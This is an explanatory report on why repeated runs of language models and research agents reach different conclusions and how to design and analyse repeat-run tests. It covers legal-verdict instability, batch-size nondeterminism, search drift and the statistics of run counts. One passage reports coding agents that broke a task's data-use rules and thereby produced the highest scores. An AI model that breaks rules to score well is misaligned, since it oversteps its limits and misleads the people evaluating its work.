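# Whether AI-generated analysis holds up under repeated runs and careful rereading

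## What it means for an analysis to hold up, and why runs differ

An AI-generated analysis is a text in which a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, uses evidence to reach a conclusion about a question. The analysis may come from a chatbot, which draws on its training and whatever the user pastes in, or from an agent, which is a model inside a larger program that lets it search, run code and use the results. Deep research systems are agents that search many web sources and write a long report with citations. People ask these systems about medicines, investments, court cases and government records. The reports are mostly fluent and well organised, but fluency is a poor guide to whether a second run would reach the same conclusion.

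A language model can give different answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on a dispute from a real appeal, with the names changed. A new Colorado law denied the names and addresses of people facing traffic and alcohol charges to anyone who meant to use them for direct solicitation. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme, who had relied on those records for their mailings, refused to sign a statement that they would not solicit. They lost their access and sued on free-speech grounds. Each model received the identical text 20 times, with every available setting chosen to minimise randomness. GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of the 20 runs, Claude 3.5 did so in 11, and Gemini 1.5 split ten to ten.

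The answers were often long legal analyses with headings and subheadings. A model ruled for the plaintiffs when it judged that the restriction went further than the state's interest required, and otherwise upheld the law. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question, across the dataset, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The opposite conclusions came from weighing the arguments differently. Someone who received only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that the next run might reach the opposite conclusion.

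Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put 500 hard legal questions to three models 20 times each, drawing each question from a federal appeal in which one of the judges dissented. Claude 3.5 changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Because the questions were chosen to be hard and the models date from 2024, these percentages cannot be assumed to apply to routine questions or current systems. Newer models still give inconsistent answers, though. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined the same artificial data samples three times and judged whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% of the time for the model labelled Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. On samples with a weak real effect, all three of its runs agreed only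 15% of the time.

### Two tests, and what neither can show

A run is one complete analysis generated from a fixed request, without access to earlier runs. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" in the same conversation does not produce a second run, because the model's input still includes the first answer. A claim is the smallest statement in a report that can be true or false by itself. The sentence "The law took effect in June and halved the number of complaints" contains two claims, and one may be true while the other is false.

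In this report, an analysis holds up if it passes two tests, regenerating and rereading. Regenerating means sending the same request several times from scratch and checking whether the runs agree in their conclusions, numbers, claims and sources. Rereading means checking whether the claims in one finished report fit each other and the evidence offered for them.

Repeated runs and careful rereading catch different faults. The Colorado memos would probably have passed a close read, since the expert found nothing wrong with the reasoning in such pairs. Only regenerating them exposed how little the verdict depended on the question. Conversely, a report may come out much the same on every run and still contain the same unsupported figure, which rereading could catch.

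The tests can expose errors but can't prove that an analysis is correct. If two runs give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If two claims in a report cannot both be true, at least one is false. But runs can agree on a wrong answer, and false claims can fit together. A bathroom scale illustrates the four combinations of agreement and correctness. Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kg steps on it several times and writes down the last reading.

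| | The reading written down is right | The reading written down is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The scale shows 70 kg every time. | The scale shows 73 kg every time, because someone set the zero point wrongly. |
| **Unstable** | The scale shows 66, 74 and then 70 kg. The last reading happens to be correct. | The scale shows 70, 66 and then 74 kg. The last reading is off by 4 kg. |

A person who repeats a weighing can see whether the readings as a set are stable (the row of the table). To check whether the reading they kept is right (the column), they need something else, such as a second scale or a known weight.

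In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal experiment, the much more stable model was no more accurate by the only measure they had, which was agreement with the actual court. Claude 3.5 was unstable on about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, yet it agreed with the court 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. A coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Agreement with a divided court is a weak measure of whether a model is right about the law, though.

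### How identical requests produce different texts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, including the request and its own output. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

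A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that a model has just written "The restriction on these records is", and that only three words are in contention, with (invented) scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0. At $T = 1$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.00, which add up to 13.34, so the first word has a probability of 7.39 / 13.34, or about 55%. Lower temperatures stretch the gaps between the scores before the exponential is taken:

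| Next word | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| necessary | 2.0 | 55.4% | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| excessive | 1.6 | 37.1% | 30.6% | 11.9% |
| unclear | 0.0 | 7.5% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |

At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the top-scoring token instead.

At any ordinary temperature, the wording of two runs will soon differ. Even with a 99% chance of matching at each token, two runs would be identical after 100 tokens only about 37% of the time, and after 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. A long report has thousands of tokens, so it is unreasonable to expect identical wording. Most of the differences are harmless, such as one synonym in place of another.

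Some differences in wording change the argument. Once the model has written "excessive", it computes every later score from text that includes that word, and the sentences that fit best explain why the law goes too far. After "necessary", the best fit is a defence of the law. A small lead in the scores for one word can therefore determine the whole argument, and the finished memo doesn't show that the other word was nearly as likely. Runs can diverge very early. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite a trace by Bjarnason and colleagues in which repeated runs of coding agents diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

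### Why temperature zero is not enough

Runs can differ even when the software always takes the top token, because of how computers add numbers. The Colorado verdicts varied even though Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had set the temperature to zero, which should have removed the randomness.

A computer stores most numbers with a limited count of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds it to 1230, then gets 1234 again and rounds it to 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order can still change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives a list of eight numbers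 that can produce 102 different sums depending on the order of addition.

A language model computes its scores from a very large number of such sums. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of addition changes mostly because of other people's traffic. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is at that moment. The programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, called kernels, divide up a sum differently for small and large batches because that is faster. So when the same question is sent twice, the sums may be rounded slightly differently.

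The server would give identical results if the batch contained exactly the same requests each time, but an individual user has no control over the rest of the batch. Many engineers had previously blamed parallel hardware, reasoning that thousands of processor threads finish in an unpredictable order, so their results get added in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that the kernels models use to produce text rarely depend on which thread finishes first, and that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same processor with the same data, gives exactly the same bits each time.

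To see how much this matters, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued the sentence on Feynman's birth with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". The two continuations presumably had almost equal scores, so a rounding difference could reverse their order. Those eight responses can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 came from later splits among the 992. When the company substituted kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

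This experiment counted different texts, so it does not show how often rounding reverses a conclusion. The first split, for example, changed no fact, because Queens is in New York City. The legal study comes closer to measuring reversals, although its models were proprietary and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only guess at the cause of the instability. There is also reason to expect more instability in reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of graphics processors, could alter the responses significantly. In reasoning models, it found that tiny differences in early tokens grew into different chains of thought and affected accuracy.

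### Attempts to make the output repeatable

The remedy moved quickly from a blog post into working software, but it slows servers down. In Thinking Machines Lab's own trial, a standard server took 26 seconds to process 1,000 short requests, and the improved deterministic version took 42. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. SGLang's main open-source rival, vLLM, has one too.

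Deterministic modes can slow a server much more under real load. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output forced a server's whole batch through the slower kernels and cut total output by 56%, and suggests that this may be why such modes were then largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74%. Later designs try to avoid the slow kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the size and layout of the batch instead. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel runs, and reports a delay per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal one, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. If those figures hold up outside the laboratory, the slowdown will no longer be much of a reason to avoid deterministic output.

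Existing deterministic modes do not always produce identical raw scores. Besides varying the batch, a server may cut a long prompt into chunks of different sizes, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied these things one at a time and compared the raw scores bit by bit. vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison with the model Llama3.1-8B, but with Gemma3-4B, all four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang that they tried showed mismatches in every category. When the test cut prompts into chunks of different sizes, neither of the two vLLM configurations matched in any of 90 comparisons. Mismatched bits do not necessarily change the words of the output, and Qin and colleagues avoid calling these results bugs. Their own server, which they verified by mathematical proof, matched in all 5,488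 comparisons across seven models, but remains slower than the ordinary modes.

Someone who buys an analysis from a hosted service cannot control most of this. The provider chooses the kernels, and some models do not accept a temperature setting. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) could not change the temperature of GPT-5-mini, which always runs at 1. They had six models analyse the same Canadian appointment records, ten times at each setting. The estimates could differ between runs even at temperature zero, largely because the models had prepared the data differently where more than one option was defensible, such as in how to treat missing values.

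### What agents add

So far the request and the evidence have stayed fixed, but an agent collects its evidence as it goes, so the evidence may change from one run to the next. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day in April 2026. A typical pair of reports shared about 1% of the web addresses that either one cited. The overlap in evidence was probably higher, because different addresses may lead to much the same information. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one system with one prompt, and they could not tell how much of the difference came from the search engine and how much from the model.

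Other experiments help to separate the two. For *DR Tulu*, a paper about an open deep research model, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) sent 100 queries of the kind that agents issue to Google twice each. When the two calls were almost simultaneous, an average of 7.67 of the top ten results appeared in both, and 5.64 kept the same rank. With a week between the calls, these averages fell to 6.01 and 2.93. A search for E. Howard Hunt, the American spy and novelist, returned his Wikipedia page first both times, but the results below it from Amazon, Goodreads and Fantastic Fiction changed order.

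That is the drift in a single query, and an agent issues several, each of which depends on what it has read so far. Shao and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 with their search tools twice over 300 questions from a benchmark called 2Wiki, which asks for short factual answers. The final answer differed in 29.3% of cases. This figure mixes search drift with the model's own variation, so it cannot be blamed on Google alone. *TaxoBench* (2026) gives some indication of the search engine's share. It had models organise research papers into a taxonomy, and when every model received the same fixed input three times, one of its main scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points. When the agents had to find the papers themselves, the scores varied more. (Steady scores do not guarantee steady content, of course, since two different taxonomies can earn the same mark.)

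An agent can give different answers on repeated runs even when its search results are held fixed. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) divide each of an agent's steps into three operations: writing a search query, summarising the results, and updating the conclusions so far. They raised the temperature to 0.5 for one operation at one step, kept everything else deterministic, and estimated how often two runs would end with different answers. Randomness in summarising led to different answers 58% of the time when introduced at the first step and 28% at the third. For updating conclusions, the figures were 59% and 32%. For query writing, the timing hardly affected the answers (37% and 36%), but the reports' individual findings varied more when the randomness came early. Early randomness can have a larger effect because the resulting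 differences have more steps left in which to grow.

Runs can also differ because tools fail. While training their model, Shao and colleagues accidentally ran out of credit with their search provider, and for a time every search returned an error. The model made more tool calls because it kept retrying, and its answers became shorter. The outage did no lasting harm to training, but a user whose only run coincided with one would get a report based on less evidence than usual, and the report might well not mention it.

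Finally, the model itself may change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 584 runs of coding agents in September 2026 and held constant everything they could, including the version of each agent and the name of each model. They could not control, or even record, which build of a model the hosting company was serving under that name. As they point out, a host may switch builds or reroute requests whenever it likes, and its servers are busier at some times than at others, so their results include any differences this caused. Two runs made months apart may therefore use different systems, even if the model's name is the same.

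If engineers removed all of these sources of variation, the Colorado question would get the same verdict every time from the same system and text. This would help with auditing, since anyone could reproduce the memo and see how it came about, but it would not make the verdict any better. Qin and colleagues state explicitly in their formal definition of determinism that a system can satisfy it while producing outputs other than those the model should produce, and even a faultless computation may start from a false premise or a misread source. Repeatability would also hide close calls. On a question where Gemini 1.5 had split ten to ten, a deterministic server would return twenty identical memos, and the reader would lose the one easy sign that the matter was close to a coin toss. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer across runs, has a related weakness, because an error that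 most runs share will win the vote.

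## Designing a repeat-run test: what to vary and how many runs to make

A repeat-run test estimates how often a fresh run of the same request would reach a different conclusion. Suppose a lender gives a model a company's accounts, asks whether to approve a loan, and gets a memo recommending approval. The lender wants to know whether the recommendation depends on the accounts or on chance variation between runs. Two or three reruns take little effort but often miss a dissenting conclusion. If the wording or the documents change between runs, the lender also can't tell what caused a disagreement.

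### The procedure in order

Before making any runs, the lender should write down the conclusion that matters and a rule for deciding whether two runs agree on it. For the loan, the rule can be that both memos say "approve" or both say "refuse". For a valuation, it might be that the two figures are within 5% of each other. Ten memos on the same accounts will agree about some things and differ about others, so someone who picks the rule after reading them can make the test pass or fail. The lender should also write down the number of runs and the grounds for discarding one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published a list of which comparisons they had planned and which they thought of after seeing the data, which helps readers treat the later ones with more caution.

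The lender then fixes the model version, documents, tools and settings, and records them with the date. The record must include more than a brand name. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 companies, but the records identified the models only as "openai", "gemini" and "perplexity", so they do not show which version wrote each answer. With an agent, the lender must also decide whether to test the search as well. Giving every run the same saved pages tests only the reasoning, while letting each run search afresh tests what a user would get.

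Each run needs a new conversation with memory switched off. An agent also needs an empty working folder, or it may find notes and code from an earlier run. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that runs made within a short period estimate a model's behaviour only at that time. A lender who plans to use the system for months should make some of the runs on other days and at other hours, and record the date and time of each.

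The record should include every run, even those that crash, time out or reach no conclusion, because such failures are rarely random. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), three runs of each of 209 combinations of model and prompt should have produced 627 outputs, but only 557 remained. A model that had failed on a prompt was more likely to fail on it again, so ignoring the missing outputs slightly biased the sample in favour of models that finish. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted failed runs as wrong answers because a user would encounter those failures too. The lender has no answer key, so it can add a third category, "no conclusion", for these runs.

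Running a test until the results settle may not show that they are stable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* describes its own attempt to find the smallest number of runs after which the running average stays close to the final average. Every series eventually meets this criterion, however erratic it is, because the running average at the last run is the final average.

After running the fixed request several times, the lender changes one thing at a time, starting with the wording, and runs each new version several times. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked models to say, as an investor, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. One variant asked which had the greater likelihood of success, and another moved the phrase about the investor's viewpoint to the end. The business descriptions stayed the same, and each condition had 20 or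 30 runs. A paraphrase must not change the question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants to keep the same task, content, answer format and level of reasoning.

Unlike a paraphrase, a change of framing adds new information to the request, such as that the lender hopes to approve the loan. It needs its own set of runs because a single sentence of framing can shift conclusions, as the section on repeated data analyses describes. Finally, sending the original request to a different model shows whether the recommendation is peculiar to one system.

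Skipping these variations can make an analysis look more dependable than it is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a paper on models that grade texts, notes that repeating a fixed prompt measures only the randomness of sampling. If a grader always gives the same scores for the same instructions, its measured reliability will be a perfect 1.000, even though rewording the instructions might have produced quite different scores.

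### How many runs it takes to find a dissent

If each run independently has a chance $d$ of reaching a dissenting conclusion, then $n$ runs produce no dissent with probability $(1-d)^n$. With a 20% chance of dissent per run, five runs produce none about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

| Chance of dissent in each run | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Runs needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
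|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

If the recommendation in the second memo is "refuse", the lender already knows that the result is unstable, and can stop if that was the only question. The lender needs many runs only to rule out a different recommendation or to measure how often one occurs.

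If ten runs all reach the same conclusion, the share of runs that would reach a different one, $d$, could still plausibly be as high as 26%. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, the rate at which ten runs would all agree only 5% of the time, and it comes from solving $(1-d)^{10} = 0.05$. Twenty agreeing runs lower the limit to 14%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick, cautious approximation (30% and 15% here).

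When the runs disagree, the lender can put a range around the observed rate of agreement. The Wilson interval does this well for small samples. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ runs agree, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning one that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For eight agreeing runs out of ten, the interval is 49% to 94%. (The simpler textbook formula gives 55% to 105%, and no rate can exceed 100%.) So a recommendation that wins eight runs to two may still be close to a coin toss. With 16 of 20 the interval narrows to 58–92%, and with 80 of 100 to 71–87%.

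For GPT-4o's 12-to-8 split on the Colorado case, the interval is 39% to 78%, so even 20 runs do not establish which answer the model tends to give.

The right number of runs depends on the purpose. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for evaluating software-engineering systems, rejects rules such as always making 100 runs, and recommends weighing the precision a decision needs against the cost. For the lender, 14 runs are a sensible minimum if a one-in-five chance of refusal would justify sending the case to a colleague. If only an even split would matter, five runs will usually reveal it.

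### How many runs it takes to compare two versions

Comparing two wordings, or two systems, takes more runs because chance affects both sides. The best measurements come from software engineering, where automated tests can check whether an attempt succeeded. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a program, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation was no smaller at temperature zero.

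The median standard deviation between runs, the typical distance of a run's score from the average, was 1.5 points. From this Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each of two agents needs:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a gain of two points, the bracket is 2.80 × 1.5 / 2 = 2.1, and twice its square is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. A gain of one point needs 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Many published gains of two or three points are based on one run of each agent.

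A single verdict is much noisier than an average over 500 tasks. Suppose the lender wants to know whether a different wording raises the refusal rate from 20% to 50%. The equivalent formula for two rates replaces $2\sigma^2$ with the sum of the two variances, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41. Multiplying by 2.80² and dividing by 0.3² gives 36 runs of each wording. With 20 runs of each, the lender would probably detect only a rise from 20% to about 60% or more. Tests of that size can detect a wording that reverses the usual verdict, but they will often miss one that changes the refusal rate by less.

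Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka showed that comparing agents on too few runs can put the weaker one ahead. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. They then calculated what someone would have concluded from only three runs of each. When two agents used the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws. Telling two such agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Those counts are based on the widest gaps observed, so they understate how many runs are needed. The researchers advise planning enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision.

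When a test covers many questions, an easy way to gain precision is to put the same questions to both versions and compare the results question by question. This removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives examples in which pairing makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

### At least one success, or all of them

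Two measures summarise repeated attempts when someone can mark each attempt right or wrong. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If $c$ out of $m$ runs of a task were right, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ counts the ways of choosing $k$ runs from $m$. Suppose that six of ten runs were right. There are 120 ways to choose three of them. Four of those choices contain only wrong runs, so pass@3 is 97%, and 20 contain only right ones, so pass^3 is 17%. The same ten runs can therefore support a very flattering figure or a very unflattering one.

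Pass@k suits work in which a reliable check can identify a successful attempt, such as writing a program that has good tests. The flight-delay task comes close to this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept whichever of three attempts scored best on a set of flights with known outcomes, and found that it also did better on a million flights the agents had never seen. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores, so anyone choosing by score alone would probably have chosen a run that broke the rules.

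The lender has no such check. If one of five loan memos is right, nothing in the set shows which one. For an analysis that someone will use once, the relevant figure is the chance that a single run succeeds (pass@1), which pass@k overstates. Pass^k is also useful because it gives the share of test questions on which all $k$ runs succeed, so that any of them would have served the user. Without an answer key, the lender can calculate only how often $k$ runs reach the same conclusion.

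Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for an agent called DeepSWE-preview. If the agent had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Runs of the same task therefore tend to have similar results and can't be counted as independent data points.

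### Why 200 runs may be worth 28 observations

The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, is the share of total variance that lies between questions and not between repeated runs of one question. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

At $\rho = 1$, every run of a question gives the same result, so a repeat adds no information about other questions. At $\rho = 0$, questions do not differ at all, and a repeat is as good as a new question. In between, $N$ questions with $R$ runs each are worth

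$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NR}{1 + (R-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. Twenty questions with ten runs each produce 200 results, but at $\rho = 0.69$ they are worth 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.69), or about 28. More runs hardly help. As $R$ grows, the value approaches $N/\rho$, which is 29 here, so even a million runs of each question would add only one more observation.

The 0.69 comes from a case where the correction undid a published finding. Von Wedel and colleagues had reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that GPT-3.5 favoured research from prestigious universities. They paired each of 30 medical abstracts with each of 30 university names, ten from each of three tiers, and asked the model 250 times whether to accept each of the 900 combinations. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier name, 37.5% with a mid-tier name and 36.7% with a low-tier one. With 225,000 decisions, even these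 small gaps were highly statistically significant.

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed the data with a model that accounted for the similarity between repeated answers. Each set of 250 repeats provided only as much information as about 1.45 independent observations.

| Comparison with mid-tier names | Treating every answer as independent | Allowing for repeats |
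|---|---|---|
| Top tier, odds ratio for acceptance (95% interval) | 1.04 (1.02–1.06), P < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95–1.22), P = 0.27 |
| Low tier, odds ratio for acceptance (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99), P = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83–1.07), P = 0.36 |

The estimates barely moved, but the intervals became wide enough to include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no preference. Gallo and colleagues describe this as a reversal from a highly significant finding to no evidence of bias, but it isn't evidence that the model was fair. They calculate that a study of this design had only a 33% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points in acceptance, whereas the uncorrected method would have put that chance at 100%. To detect such a gap reliably, the study needed more abstracts rather than more repeats.

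Von Wedel and colleagues replied that a model's randomness might make its repeated answers independent. The disagreement depends partly on what the study is meant to describe. Repeated answers add evidence about how GPT-3.5 treats each of those 900 combinations, but the 250th answer about the same abstract adds almost no evidence about whether the model favours prestigious universities in general.

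In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. Pooling all the runs produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99 problems. When the researchers allowed for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

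Similarly, a lender who wants to know how stable one recommendation is should rerun that request, and the tables and intervals above apply directly. To find out whether the model is any good at judging loans, the lender needs to test it on more companies.

### Where to spend the runs

For a conclusion about a system in general, the number of questions usually matters most. The variance of an average score over $N$ questions with $R$ runs each is $\sigma_b^2/N + \sigma_w^2/(NR)$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same question. If the total number of runs is fixed, the second term is constant, and only adding questions reduces the first. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. At that ratio, 400 runs give a 68% smaller standard error with 100 questions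 run four times each than with ten questions run 40 times each.

Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals for new problems by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation to average out. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition might help more at higher temperatures.

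Estimating the two variances still requires repeated runs, and the two papers disagree about how many. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per question, and 32 for hard ones, because their estimates of the intraclass correlation kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall seems to come from their formula, which uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the variance between questions. With only a few runs, those averages still contain run-to-run noise. Zhou and colleagues subtract that noise first, and found that two or three runs per problem were enough.

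A system can have a high intraclass correlation and still be inconsistent from run to run. On that same level of GAIA, GPT-5 scored 0.63, and Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the rise from GPT-4o's 0.30 as a gain in consistency. But their own variances imply that GPT-5's runs disagreed more often. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is twice the variance within questions, or about 19% for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o got only 6.6% of the answers right, so its runs mostly agreed because they were wrong, and its correlation was low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it. The rate at which pairs of runs disagree is easier to interpret and should be reported alongside any intraclass correlation.

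Tests that also vary the wording and the model can split the variance further. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, separates the effects of resampling, phrasing, model, and version or date, as well as their interactions. Leaving out the interactions, the variance of an average over $N$ questions, $V$ wordings, $M$ models and $R$ repeats is roughly

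$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{NVMR}$$

Each source of variation adds uncertainty to the result, and that uncertainty shrinks only when the test includes more examples of that source. Every call is another example of run-to-run variation, so a call that uses a new question or wording reduces run-to-run uncertainty as a repeat would, while also reducing the uncertainty from the choice of question or wording.

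Messing recommends running a small pilot that combines all the factors, then spending the budget on whichever factor contributes most to the variance. In a test of whether chatbot answers were safe, the choice of model to judge the answers accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average. The wording on its own and the repeats each contributed less than 0.5%. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only a further 5%. On a set of exam questions with known answers, asking everything three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget according to the pilot.

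Repeats matter more for open-ended work. When models had to think of new uses for plastic bottles, resampling accounted for 10.6 to 33.7% of the variance, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026). That range describes single responses, which is closer to the situation of someone who gets one response and uses it. It is not directly comparable with Messing's percentages, which describe averages over many responses.

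Splits like these can be fragile. Żatuchin analysed answers in eight languages, each rated positive, neutral or negative by a program. Language appeared to account for 26.5% of the variance in the ratings. Without the English answers, the figure fell to 5.1%, whereas leaving out any other language hardly changed it. English answers received 591 of the 668 negative ratings but made up only an eighth of all answers. The rating program had been trained on tweets in eight languages, of which the study used only English. The program may have rated English differently, or the English answers may really have been more negative, and the data can't show which. Most of the remaining variance was not pure run-to-run noise, since it included interactions that the statistical model left out. An earlier version of the paper used the split to recommend how many repeats, prompts, providers and languages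 to use, but Żatuchin has withdrawn that advice. Anyone planning a test from a pilot can make the same check by leaving out one language, model or wording at a time and seeing whether the split changes much.

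## Comparing long reports from separate runs

Two loan memos that both recommend approval may still rest on different figures and sources. A comparison of long reports can therefore go from coarse to fine: the verdict, the key numbers, the individual claims, the named entities (the people, companies, products and places that a memo mentions) and the sources. Reports can agree at one level and differ at the next, so each level needs its own result. Suppose that the lender's agent can also search the web, and that two of its memos compare like this (with invented figures):

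| Level | First memo | Second memo | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | approve | approve | same |
| Debt as a multiple of yearly earnings | 3.1 | 3.2 | within 5% |
| Claims | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Named entities | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Sources | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The lender can check the first two rows by eye, using the rules it wrote down before the runs. Verdicts are easier to compare if the lender asks for every run to end with one option from a fixed list, because "approve, subject to a review of unpaid invoices" could otherwise count as either answer. Numbers match only if they have the same definition, unit and date. The last three rows take more work, since someone has to extract the items and decide which are the same.

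### Why a similarity score is a poor shortcut

Software can also compare two texts without extracting anything. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual score for two lists $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

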